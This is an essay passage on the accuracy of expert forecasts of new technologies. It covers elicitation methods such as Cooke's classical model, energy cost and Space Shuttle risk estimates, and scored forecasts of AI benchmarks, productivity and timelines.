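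Familiar structures rarely fail, even though engineers predict their behaviour so badly, partly because engineers do not rely on prediction alone. They add safety margins, and they can often watch for trouble and respond, as the road builders at Ballina did. With a new technology, nobody knows whether the customary margin is large enough or which warning signs to watch for. Some failures that people blame on novelty may therefore begin with ordinary prediction errors that established practice would have kept from causing failure in an older technology. Wider prediction ranges and larger margins would help prevent such failures even if nobody learned anything new about the technology.

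Blind trials provide much less evidence about failures caused by an unsuspected mechanism. Sandia told its entrants that the specimen would break and asked them how. Boeing's engineers had no comparable warning about the 787's battery. A trial closer to their situation would give engineers a complete design and ask them what, if anything, will go wrong.

Disagreement is the only one of the three kinds of error that a manager can see before the outcome is known. If several engineers' independent predictions differ by a factor of ten, at least some of them are badly wrong, and she should not rely on any one of them without further tests. Close agreement is less informative, because the engineers may all be wrong. De Havilland and the Air Registration Board agreed about the Comet's cabin and were wrong, and all 21 Sandia teams expected the metal to stretch at a point where the cameras recorded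 slight compression.

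## Structured expert elicitation and its record on new technologies

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining one set of probabilities from experts. A company with a new design needs such a set to act on, whereas a blind trial may produce dozens of conflicting predictions. The analysts who run an elicitation try to prevent common errors of judgement, and some also measure how well each expert judges. Analysts have used the procedure to study volcanoes, melting ice sheets, food poisoning and the spread of radioactive material from nuclear accidents.

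### How a formal elicitation works

Suppose a manufacturer wants to know how many times people will be able to charge a new type of battery before it loses a fifth of its capacity. The procedures described by O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, and by Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, differ in detail but have most of these steps in common:

1. The analyst defines the quantity so precisely that all the experts would agree on its value if they saw the results. For the battery, the definition would have to include the temperature and the charging speed.
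2. The analyst recruits a small group, often four to eight experts, who between them hold all the main views in the field.
3. The analyst collects the evidence in a dossier, and the experts add anything that is missing. Without it, they may rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, such as their own recent work.
4. The experts learn to express uncertainty as probabilities and practise on a trial question.
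5. Each expert gives the highest and lowest plausible values before any best estimate, because people who start from a best estimate tend to stay too close to it. The analyst challenges these limits, and the expert then gives values in between.
6. The analyst records the experts' reasons along with their numbers, and either combines the answers or presents them side by side.

Morgan illustrates the fifth step with a colleague who says the drive to the airport could take 45 minutes at most. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and he raises his maximum to 65 minutes. He had the relevant experience but did not use it until someone questioned him.

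Analysts ask experts for numerical probabilities because people understand words such as "likely" very differently. When members of a scientific committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency gave the lowest probability they would call "likely", their answers ranged over four orders of magnitude.

Analysts also try not to suggest numbers to the experts. O'Hagan asked people on his training courses for the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in 2011, and the probability that there were more than 2 million. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both figures.

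### Cooke's classical model

A careful procedure may improve experts' judgements, but it does not show whether those judgements are good. In the 1980s Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed a method, now called the classical model, that tests experts with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The experts answer these as well as the client's questions.

For each question, an expert gives three values that she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true value. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, to which she gives probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If she is well calibrated, the four ranges should contain about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to 20 seed questions.

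Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how the model scores her. With M seed questions, let p be the probability she gave to a range and s the share of true answers that fell in it. The test statistic adds up the results for the four ranges:

2M × Σ s ln(s/p)

The statistic is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score near zero means chance is an unlikely explanation for the mismatch.

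Suppose that 4, 6, 6 and 4 of the 20 true answers fall in an engineer's four ranges.

| Range | Expected answers | Actual answers | Contribution to the statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below her 5% value | 1 | 4 | 11.1 |
| Between her 5% and 50% values | 9 | 6 | −4.9 |
| Between her 50% and 95% values | 9 | 6 | −4.9 |
| Above her 95% value | 1 | 4 | 11.1 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 12.4 |

A statistic of 12.4 gives a calibration score of about 0.006. Eight true answers fell outside her 90% ranges instead of the expected two, so she is badly overconfident.

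The score depends heavily on the number of questions. If she had answered only ten, with the same proportions in each range, her score would be about 0.10. Analysts often accept any score above 0.05, so she would pass even though her 90% ranges missed the true value on four of the ten questions. The chi-squared approximation is also poor with so few questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a typical one-day workshop, and they warn against reading much into small differences between scores.

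An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the whole span of the experts' answers and the true value, if known, and extends it by a tenth at each end. If r is the share of this span that one of the expert's ranges covers, her information score is:

Σ p ln(p/r)

For a percentage that could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, while one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores about 0.55.

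The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. Each remaining expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. Software can choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

Suppose the overconfident engineer has an information score of 1.15 and a colleague has a score of 0.55. The true answers fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 times in the colleague's four ranges, which gives him a calibration score of 0.62. He would receive 98% of the weight, even though his ranges are less informative, because his calibration score is about a hundred times as high as hers.

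### Do performance weights help?

Most experts do badly on seed questions. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate in the 33 studies done with the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. Combining the experts' forecasts helps a great deal, and researchers disagree mainly about whether weighting experts by performance works better than taking a simple average.

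Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies. The panels had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights on the seed questions in all but one study, but this is a weak test because the weights were fitted to the answers to those same questions.

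For a fairer test, they calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions, scored the forecasts on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every way of dividing the questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, the probability of doing better in so many studies would be about 0.001. However, the typical advantage was smaller, with a combined score for calibration and information 1.44 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.36 times in the weaker test.

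Performance weights did better overall than equal weights because they gave narrower ranges. Their forecasts were about twice as informative, but their average calibration score was only about 75% as high. The better method therefore depends on the decision. A manufacturer setting the price of a battery may benefit from a narrower range even if it is slightly less reliable, while an engineer deciding how thick to make the wall between two cells has more reason to prefer the better-calibrated forecast.

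Equal weights did surprisingly well on calibration. In Colson and Cooke's results, the simple average scored above 0.05 in 32 of the 33 studies, although most individual experts did not. The test was fair because nobody had fitted equal weights to the answers, but it was undemanding because there were so few questions.

The average of the experts' distributions does well because it widens when they disagree. For example, if one expert answers 5, 15 and 25 and another answers 40, 50 and 60, the average covers both sets of values. Some analysts instead average the answers themselves, which gives 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5. Much of this narrower range lies between the two experts' ranges, where neither expected the true value to be. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis in which forecasts made this way failed the calibration test in 18 of the 33 studies.

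### Objections to the classical model

Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weights could predict the answers to questions that had not been used to set the weights. In 2008 he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the forecast on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily have happened by chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

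Cooke argues that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, weighting them by how well they predicted the results gives each half the weight, and their combined forecast for heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert seems four times as credible as the second. The forecast for heads rises to 68%, which leaves only a 32% chance for the removed tail. If the analyst removes a head instead, the forecast for heads falls to 32%. The test therefore tends to favour the experts who did worst on the removed question.

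This is a good reason to distrust Clemen's test when there are few seed questions. The same effect probably also puts performance weights at a disadvantage when analysts remove 20% of the questions, which makes the 26 wins more impressive. But the example shows how much the weights can depend on a single answer. In 12 of the 33 studies, the most commonly used version of performance weights produced a forecast with exactly the same scores as the best expert, evidently because that expert had all the weight. The client in such a study had paid for a panel but was relying on one person, selected by her answers to perhaps ten questions.

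Another objection is that Colson and Cooke judged the forecasts by the same score that the weights are designed to improve, and that Cooke helped to invent the method. Justin Eggstaff and his colleagues provide some evidence from a different measure. They tested every possible division of the seed questions in 62 earlier studies and found that the middle value from performance weights was closer to the truth in 74% of comparisons. The 75 million comparisons reused the same experts and questions many times, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent comparisons would be.

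O'Hagan doubts that people can judge 5% and 95% values. He asked course participants to imagine driving a taxi passenger to Heathrow Airport. Some gave a journey time that they were 95% sure not to exceed, while others gave one that they were "almost sure" not to exceed. In both groups, the first answers averaged about 90 minutes. The experiment was small, but it suggests that people asked for a 95% limit choose a value that feels safe. O'Hagan prefers to ask experts to divide the possible values into equally likely parts.

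### Methods that rely on discussion

O'Hagan helped develop SHELF, a method in which experts agree on a forecast by discussion. They first write down their judgements privately, then reveal them and explain their reasons. A trained facilitator draws out the quieter members and restrains the dominant ones. The experts will still disagree at the end, so the facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. O'Hagan reports that every group he has worked with has agreed on an answer.

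In 2014 O'Hagan used SHELF with five experts to forecast long-term illness in 2035 among people in the UK aged 85 and over. The group gave a 20% probability to an increase of more than 4% in the rate of illness, though only one of the experts had privately given it less than 25%. O'Hagan says that the group had reasons for the lower figure, but he admits that the written record leaves them out. Readers can see from the private answers that the estimate changed, but they cannot tell whether the experts learned from each other or merely talked themselves into greater confidence.

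In IDEA, experts make private estimates, discuss them with a facilitator, and then make second private estimates, which the analyst averages. The analyst can also include seed questions and performance weights. IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts exchange anonymous summaries over several rounds, usually without meeting. The European Food Safety Authority's first attempt to elicit probabilities in this way failed because the experts had not read or had not understood the emailed instructions.

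Discussion has an important advantage when a technology is new, because a panel member who knows about a failure mechanism can explain it to the others, who can then change their estimates. In Cooke's model the experts do not discuss their answers, so her knowledge affects the forecast only through the weight given to her estimates, which could be zero. But discussion can also spread a mistake. An impartial observer listening to de Havilland and the Air Registration Board would probably have accepted their mistaken rule about metal fatigue.

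Nobody has compared the methods properly. A good experiment would randomly assign many real experts to different methods and ask them about quantities in their own field whose values later become known. Without such an experiment, O'Hagan considers it impossible to say which method is best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* likewise reports a lack of evidence for almost every choice an analyst has to make.

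### Do good scores carry over to a new technology?

Seed questions test experts on things that somebody already knows or can soon find out. The classical model assumes that experts who do well on them will also do well on the client's questions, which concern things that nobody can yet measure. Cooke's critics and supporters have tested whether scores on some seed questions predict scores on others in the same study. Analysts can rarely check experts' answers to the client's questions, because the true answers seldom become known.

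For a familiar technology the assumption is reasonable, because the analyst can choose seed questions that closely resemble the client's. Hanea and Nane consider the best seed questions to be predictions about the same subject, such as figures that an official report will publish next month, and treat past data from a neighbouring subject as a last resort. For a new technology, the analyst often has only data from neighbouring subjects, and Hanea and Nane write that "we are yet to learn" how well experts extrapolate from them.

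In one example, a parasite had begun to infect a new species of oyster. The analysts had no data on this combination, so they asked experts about the same parasite in another oyster and about another parasite in the same oyster. Boeing could have done something similar for the 787's batteries by asking about lithium-ion cells in factories and nickel-cadmium batteries in aircraft. An expert might have answered both kinds of question well without knowing that a swelling lithium-ion cell could send a large current through a grounded battery case.

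Expertise may also fail to carry over between kinds of question about the same technology. Hanea and Nane cite two studies that compared how well experts judged single quantities with how well they judged the relationship between quantities. The experts who did better on one tended to do worse on the other. This matters for safety because a backup protects a system only if it seldom fails together with the main unit. An analyst who tests experts on the failure rates of single components learns little about how well they judge the probability of a joint failure.

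Engineers can reduce the problem once they have a prototype. Before each round of tests, the analyst can ask the experts to predict the results, which provides seed questions about the new technology. For the new battery, they might predict how much capacity it will lose in its first 200 charges. These questions would probably be a better guide than questions about older batteries, but they would mostly test predictions of ordinary behaviour. An expert could predict the loss of capacity accurately and still not foresee a fire in the battery's tenth year.

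Researchers could also measure how quickly experts' scores decline as the technology becomes less familiar. They would ask the same experts about an established technology, a closely related one and a new one, and check whether those who scored best on the first also scored best on the last. If the ranking changed completely, performance weights from the established technology would be worthless for the new one, and equal weights would be safer.

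### When not to use elicitation

Some questions have no experts who can reliably predict the answer. Morgan points out that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it. He trusts experts more on questions of natural or social science that they can answer with data and well-tested models, and less on questions where the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. An engineer may therefore be good at predicting the strength of a new alloy but poor at predicting how customers will misuse the product made from it.

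Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, also warns against using elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. He recommends it only when even the best research won't tell decision-makers enough in time. By this standard, Boeing should not have asked a panel whether a short circuit would spread from one battery cell to the next, because more tests could have answered the question before the aircraft entered service.

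Even when elicitation is appropriate, Morgan generally prefers not to combine the experts' answers. Experts may disagree because they have different theories of how something works, and an average may represent nobody's view. Suppose half of a panel believes that a new failure mechanism exists and expects one failure in 100 uses, while the other half expects one in a million. The average is about one in 200. A manager who sees only this figure will miss the most useful finding, that the panel disagrees about whether the mechanism exists and that an experiment might settle it.

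Analysts can also ask about the structure of a problem before they ask for numbers. Morgan has experts sort cards that each name a factor affecting the result, and he includes blank cards for factors he has missed. For a new technology, a failure mechanism that an expert adds on a blank card could matter more than any probability the experts give. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends elicitation for choosing a model's boundaries and assumptions as well as its numbers.

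### Forecasts of energy costs

Energy technologies offer a rare chance to check experts' answers to the questions clients actually asked. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts of six technologies' costs, made up to ten years earlier, with actual costs in 2019. They also tested simple statistical models, which assume that past trends will continue. Costs fall by a fixed percentage each year in the models based on Moore's law, and each time total production doubles in those based on Wright's law. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, ten doublings cut it by almost 90%.

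The models did better than the experts. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often, and their median forecasts were closer to it for five of the six technologies. But neither method did well, since both produced median forecasts that were too high for five of the six, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

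The researchers do not conclude that models are always better. Six technologies are a small sample, and the errors were probably related, because the same policies and market forces affected much of the energy industry. Models also need past data, which a really new technology does not have, so experts may be the only source of estimates.

Wind power shows the same pattern. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that costs fell far faster between 2015 and 2020 than experts had predicted in 2015. A new survey in 2020 forecast costs for 2050 that were half as high as those in the earlier forecasts. Such a large revision in five years suggests that the 2015 experts were too sure of their 2050 figures, although nobody yet knows whether the new forecasts are more accurate.

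Solar power and batteries have become cheaper still. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at about 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, roughly 90% less than in 2010. BloombergNEF put the average price of lithium-ion battery packs at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, more than 90% below the 2010 price after inflation. Both fell by about 15% a year on average. *Clean technology cost projections* cites recent studies in which many forecasts for both technologies were still too pessimistic.

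A modest error in the annual rate becomes very large over such periods. Someone who expected battery prices to fall by 5% a year from 2010 would have predicted a drop of about half by 2025, leaving the forecast price more than six times too high. Yet 5% a year may have seemed optimistic to an engineer considering each improvement separately. A forecast for 15 years ahead needs a much wider range than one for next year, but Meng and colleagues found that experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than those from the models.

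Experts may be more useful if analysts ask them about the technology instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex each component is and how much it must be adapted to each site. Analysts then use data from older technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast costs will fall. The paper reports that the method's cost ranges for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This check came after the costs were known, so it is weaker evidence than a blind prediction. But it is sensible to ask experts for ratings and leave the estimates to analysts, and this fits Strigini's view that experts are better at noticing features of a design than at turning them into probabilities.

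### The risk of flying on the Space Shuttle

Unlike the experts who underestimated progress in energy, people at NASA were too optimistic about the Space Shuttle's safety. After Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about one in 100, among working engineers, to one in 100,000, among managers. At one in 100,000, Feynman pointed out, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

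Feynman also ran a small elicitation. He asked three engineers and their manager to write down, without conferring, the probability that an engine failure would prevent the Shuttle from completing a flight. The engineers' answers were about one in 200 or one in 300. The manager wrote that reliability could not be quantified and that NASA judged it from past experience, quality control and engineering judgement. When Feynman pressed him for a number, he said one in 100,000. His estimate was several hundred times lower than the engineers', though all four men worked on the same engine.

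The Shuttle's record before the accident could not have settled the disagreement. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If the risk on each flight had been one in 100, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row would have been 79%, compared with almost 100% if the risk had been one in 100,000. The successes were only slight evidence for the managers' view, although they may have felt like strong confirmation.

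Around the end of the programme in 2011, NASA used three decades of experience to recalculate the risk of losing the Shuttle on each of the first flights, and concluded that it had been roughly one in ten. On this estimate, the engineers' figure of one in 100 was about ten times too low, and the managers' figure was about 10,000 times too low.

NASA's calculation is also uncertain, and it was made with hindsight. If every flight before the accident had carried a one in ten risk, the chance of 24 successes would have been only 8%. Either NASA was lucky or the true risk was somewhat lower. The programme lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, about one in 68, but this average includes later flights that improvements had made safer. Even so, a risk of one in 100,000 is not credible, because the chance of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights would then have been one in 4,000.

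A better estimate was available before the accident. Feynman reported that a safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, about one in 24. The Shuttle had two such rockets, so at that rate its risk would be about one in 12 per flight. This is close to NASA's later figure, but partly by coincidence, since NASA also counted other dangers, such as damage to the heat shield. The safety officer thought that one in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, and that special care might reduce this to one in 100. Even at one in 100 per rocket, the two rockets alone would have carried a risk of about one in 50 per flight.

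NASA officials replied that the old rockets had carried no crew and that a crewed vehicle had to be far more reliable. This explained why the Shuttle needed to be more reliable but gave no evidence that it was. Feynman suspected that managers either wanted to reassure the government, which paid for the programme, or sincerely believed their figure. If they wanted to reassure the government, better calibration training would not have helped. An analyst would have had to ask people with no stake in the answer, or let the managers answer anonymously.

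These cases do not show a general bias towards optimism or pessimism that an analyst could correct by moving every estimate in the same direction. They are also far from a random sample, since people remember solar power because it became so cheap and the managers' estimate because Challenger was lost. But in both fields, simple statistics from earlier experience did better than many of the experts. The cost models used the technology's own past prices, and the safety officer used the failures of other rockets. He still had to decide how much of that record applied to the Shuttle, and each allowance he made for better engineering moved his estimate further from the figure NASA eventually reached.

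## How well experts have forecast AI

Researchers can score many forecasts about AI within a few years because developers release new models every few months and test them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. In the forecasts scored so far, most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests, while some overestimated how much it would help people with practical work.

### The tournament of 2022

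In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The 169 participants were either specialists in one of these subjects or superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the scores.

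Four of the questions were about AI's performance on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
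| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The results surprised both groups, but the specialists had thought each one two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. If the four questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to one. But all four results came from the same rapid improvement in large language models, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single question would, as with the seven engineers who predicted the failure of one embankment.

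The AI specialists may also have done better because they were more optimistic, not because they understood AI better. Climate specialists were also more optimistic than superforecasters, but their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

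Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them in the bottom 3% of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, both of which simple rules predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule.

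### What a later panel expected

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. Among other things, they forecast the time horizons of AI models, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates these models. METR gives models software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three hours.

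Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, scored some of the panel's forecasts and his own. The table combines the results in Todd (2026), *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, with the time-horizon figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Todd says his forecasts for the first two rows were higher than most.

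| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
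| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest errors were on benchmarks, where scores reached more than twice the forecast well before the target date. Forecasts of use and revenue were also too low, but by much less. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or total economic output by now. He chose which forecasts to discuss, so his list is not a fair sample of the panel's questions.

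Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Early in 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* confirms that several measures sped up around 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. He had also thought of benchmark scores as rising by equal amounts. If a score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points in each interval will be far too low within a few intervals.

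Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a list of seven famous questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

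The panel's answer was less wrong than it may seem, because 60% by 2040 allows for early success. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and events with a 6% chance do happen. Todd had given 7% for success by the end of 2027. The panel also disagreed widely, which the median alone does not show. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave about 80% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

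### Biological misuse

Forecasters sometimes predict that an ability is years away when a model may already have it. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving, which most of the experts did not expect before 2030. Tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, suggested that a model had done it by April 2025, before the study was published.

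Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied that the risk had already risen fivefold. But an expert who expected the ability in the 2030s may have imagined it arriving with many other advances. After learning that a model could pass the test in 2025, she might reasonably conclude that passing it was a weaker sign of danger than she had thought.

A trial with real laboratory work gives some support to that second view. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to have either access to AI models or only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

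So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. Without AI, 6.6% of people succeeded, and groups of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if AI raised that to about 22%. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

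The forecasts and the trial measured different things. The experts underestimated how soon a model would do well on a written test, while the trial found no clear sign that models of about the same date helped novices do the work. This is the problem of relevance again, since a test score can be accurate and still be a poor guide to what people will achieve. The trial also does not settle how dangerous AI is in biology, because it involved novices and mid-2025 models and gives little information about trained biologists or later models.

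### How much faster AI makes programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial in which people expected too much of AI. METR, which ran the trial, recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large, established software projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each one. Before starting, the programmers predicted how much time AI would save, as did outside experts in economics and machine learning.

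In February 2026 METR reported results from a later study, which included some of the same programmers. The table shows how long it would take with AI to do work that takes 100 minutes without it. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Programmers' prediction | 76 |
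| Programmers' estimate after doing the work | 80 |
| Measured in early 2025 | 119 (102–139) |
| Measured later, returning programmers | 82 (62–109) |
| Measured later, new programmers | 96 (85–109) |

In the first trial, AI slowed the programmers down, although everyone had predicted that it would save time. The people who knew the work best made the least inaccurate prediction. Even after finishing the tasks, the programmers believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time. Correcting this belief required random assignment, because in daily work a programmer sees how long a task takes with AI but not how long the same task would have taken without it.

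The later results suggest that the forecasters' main error may have been expecting the speedup too early. The estimate for the returning programmers is close to what the programmers in the first trial had predicted, though its range still includes a slowdown. METR also warned that the new figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers had become so used to AI that they declined to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without it, so the experiment may have missed the tasks on which AI helps most. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

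The first trial was also narrow because its programmers knew their own projects extremely well, which probably left AI less to contribute than on unfamiliar code. The experts might have predicted better for ordinary programmers, but nobody tested that.

### Which research ideas will work

AI researchers might be expected to predict the results of experiments in their own field better than they predict AI's effects on society. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well experts predict experimental results, using pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The experts read descriptions of both ideas and chose the one they thought had scored better on a set of benchmarks.

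In language processing, the experts chose correctly 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A language model that could search for related papers, and that had been trained on thousands of earlier pairs with known answers, chose correctly 64.4% of the time. Leading models without this training did no better than chance, even when they could search the same papers. Human researchers get far less of this feedback, because they typically learn the outcomes of only a few ideas a year, most of them their own.

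The task was harder than many real decisions. Researchers rarely publish ideas that fail completely, so the experts had to choose between two ideas that had each seemed worth reporting. They might have been much better at rejecting hopeless ideas. Even so, the result is a warning against relying on intuition to choose between two plausible new methods when an experiment could compare them.

### Surveys about distant dates

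The most frequently quoted forecasts will take the longest to check. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047.

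The 50% date was about 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. It hardly changed in those six years, then moved by 13 years in little more than one. ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys, and it is reasonable to revise a forecast after learning something. But a well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she could, she should make it immediately. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* draws this lesson from how other forecasters changed their dates.

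The answers also depend on the wording. The researchers asked another randomly chosen group when machines would be able to carry out every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later. A policy-maker could therefore use the same survey to justify either preparing within a generation or leaving the matter to later generations.

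Analysts' choices add further uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gave only three combinations of a year and a probability. Analysts have to fit a curve to these points and then combine thousands of curves. If three researchers give probabilities of 10%, 20% and 90% for the same year, the mean is 40% but the median is 20%, and the analyst has to decide which one represents the group.

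LEAP's panel survey of April and May 2026 defines its milestone more precisely. AI reaches it when a commercial system can outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039.

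Asking panellists to predict the panel's own verdict lets the institute settle a vague question, but it can confuse readers. LEAP had earlier asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario, and the answer was 23%. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that a predicted share is not a probability, and the institute reworded its report. Every panellist could be sure that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, and therefore sure that most of the panel would not.

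Two forecasts in the 2026 survey also seem inconsistent. METR's best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That means doubling about every seven months, which *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives as the long-run pace for METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. Yet the median expert did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. For both forecasts to be right, the doubling time would have to lengthen to roughly three years as soon as 2026 ended. It seems more likely that the experts extended a trend to answer the first question and relied on a general impression to answer the second than that they expected progress to slow so sharply.

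The first forecast was already too low. Before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for a model from April, so AI had almost reached the level that some panellists were predicting for December.

### Trend lines and current measurements

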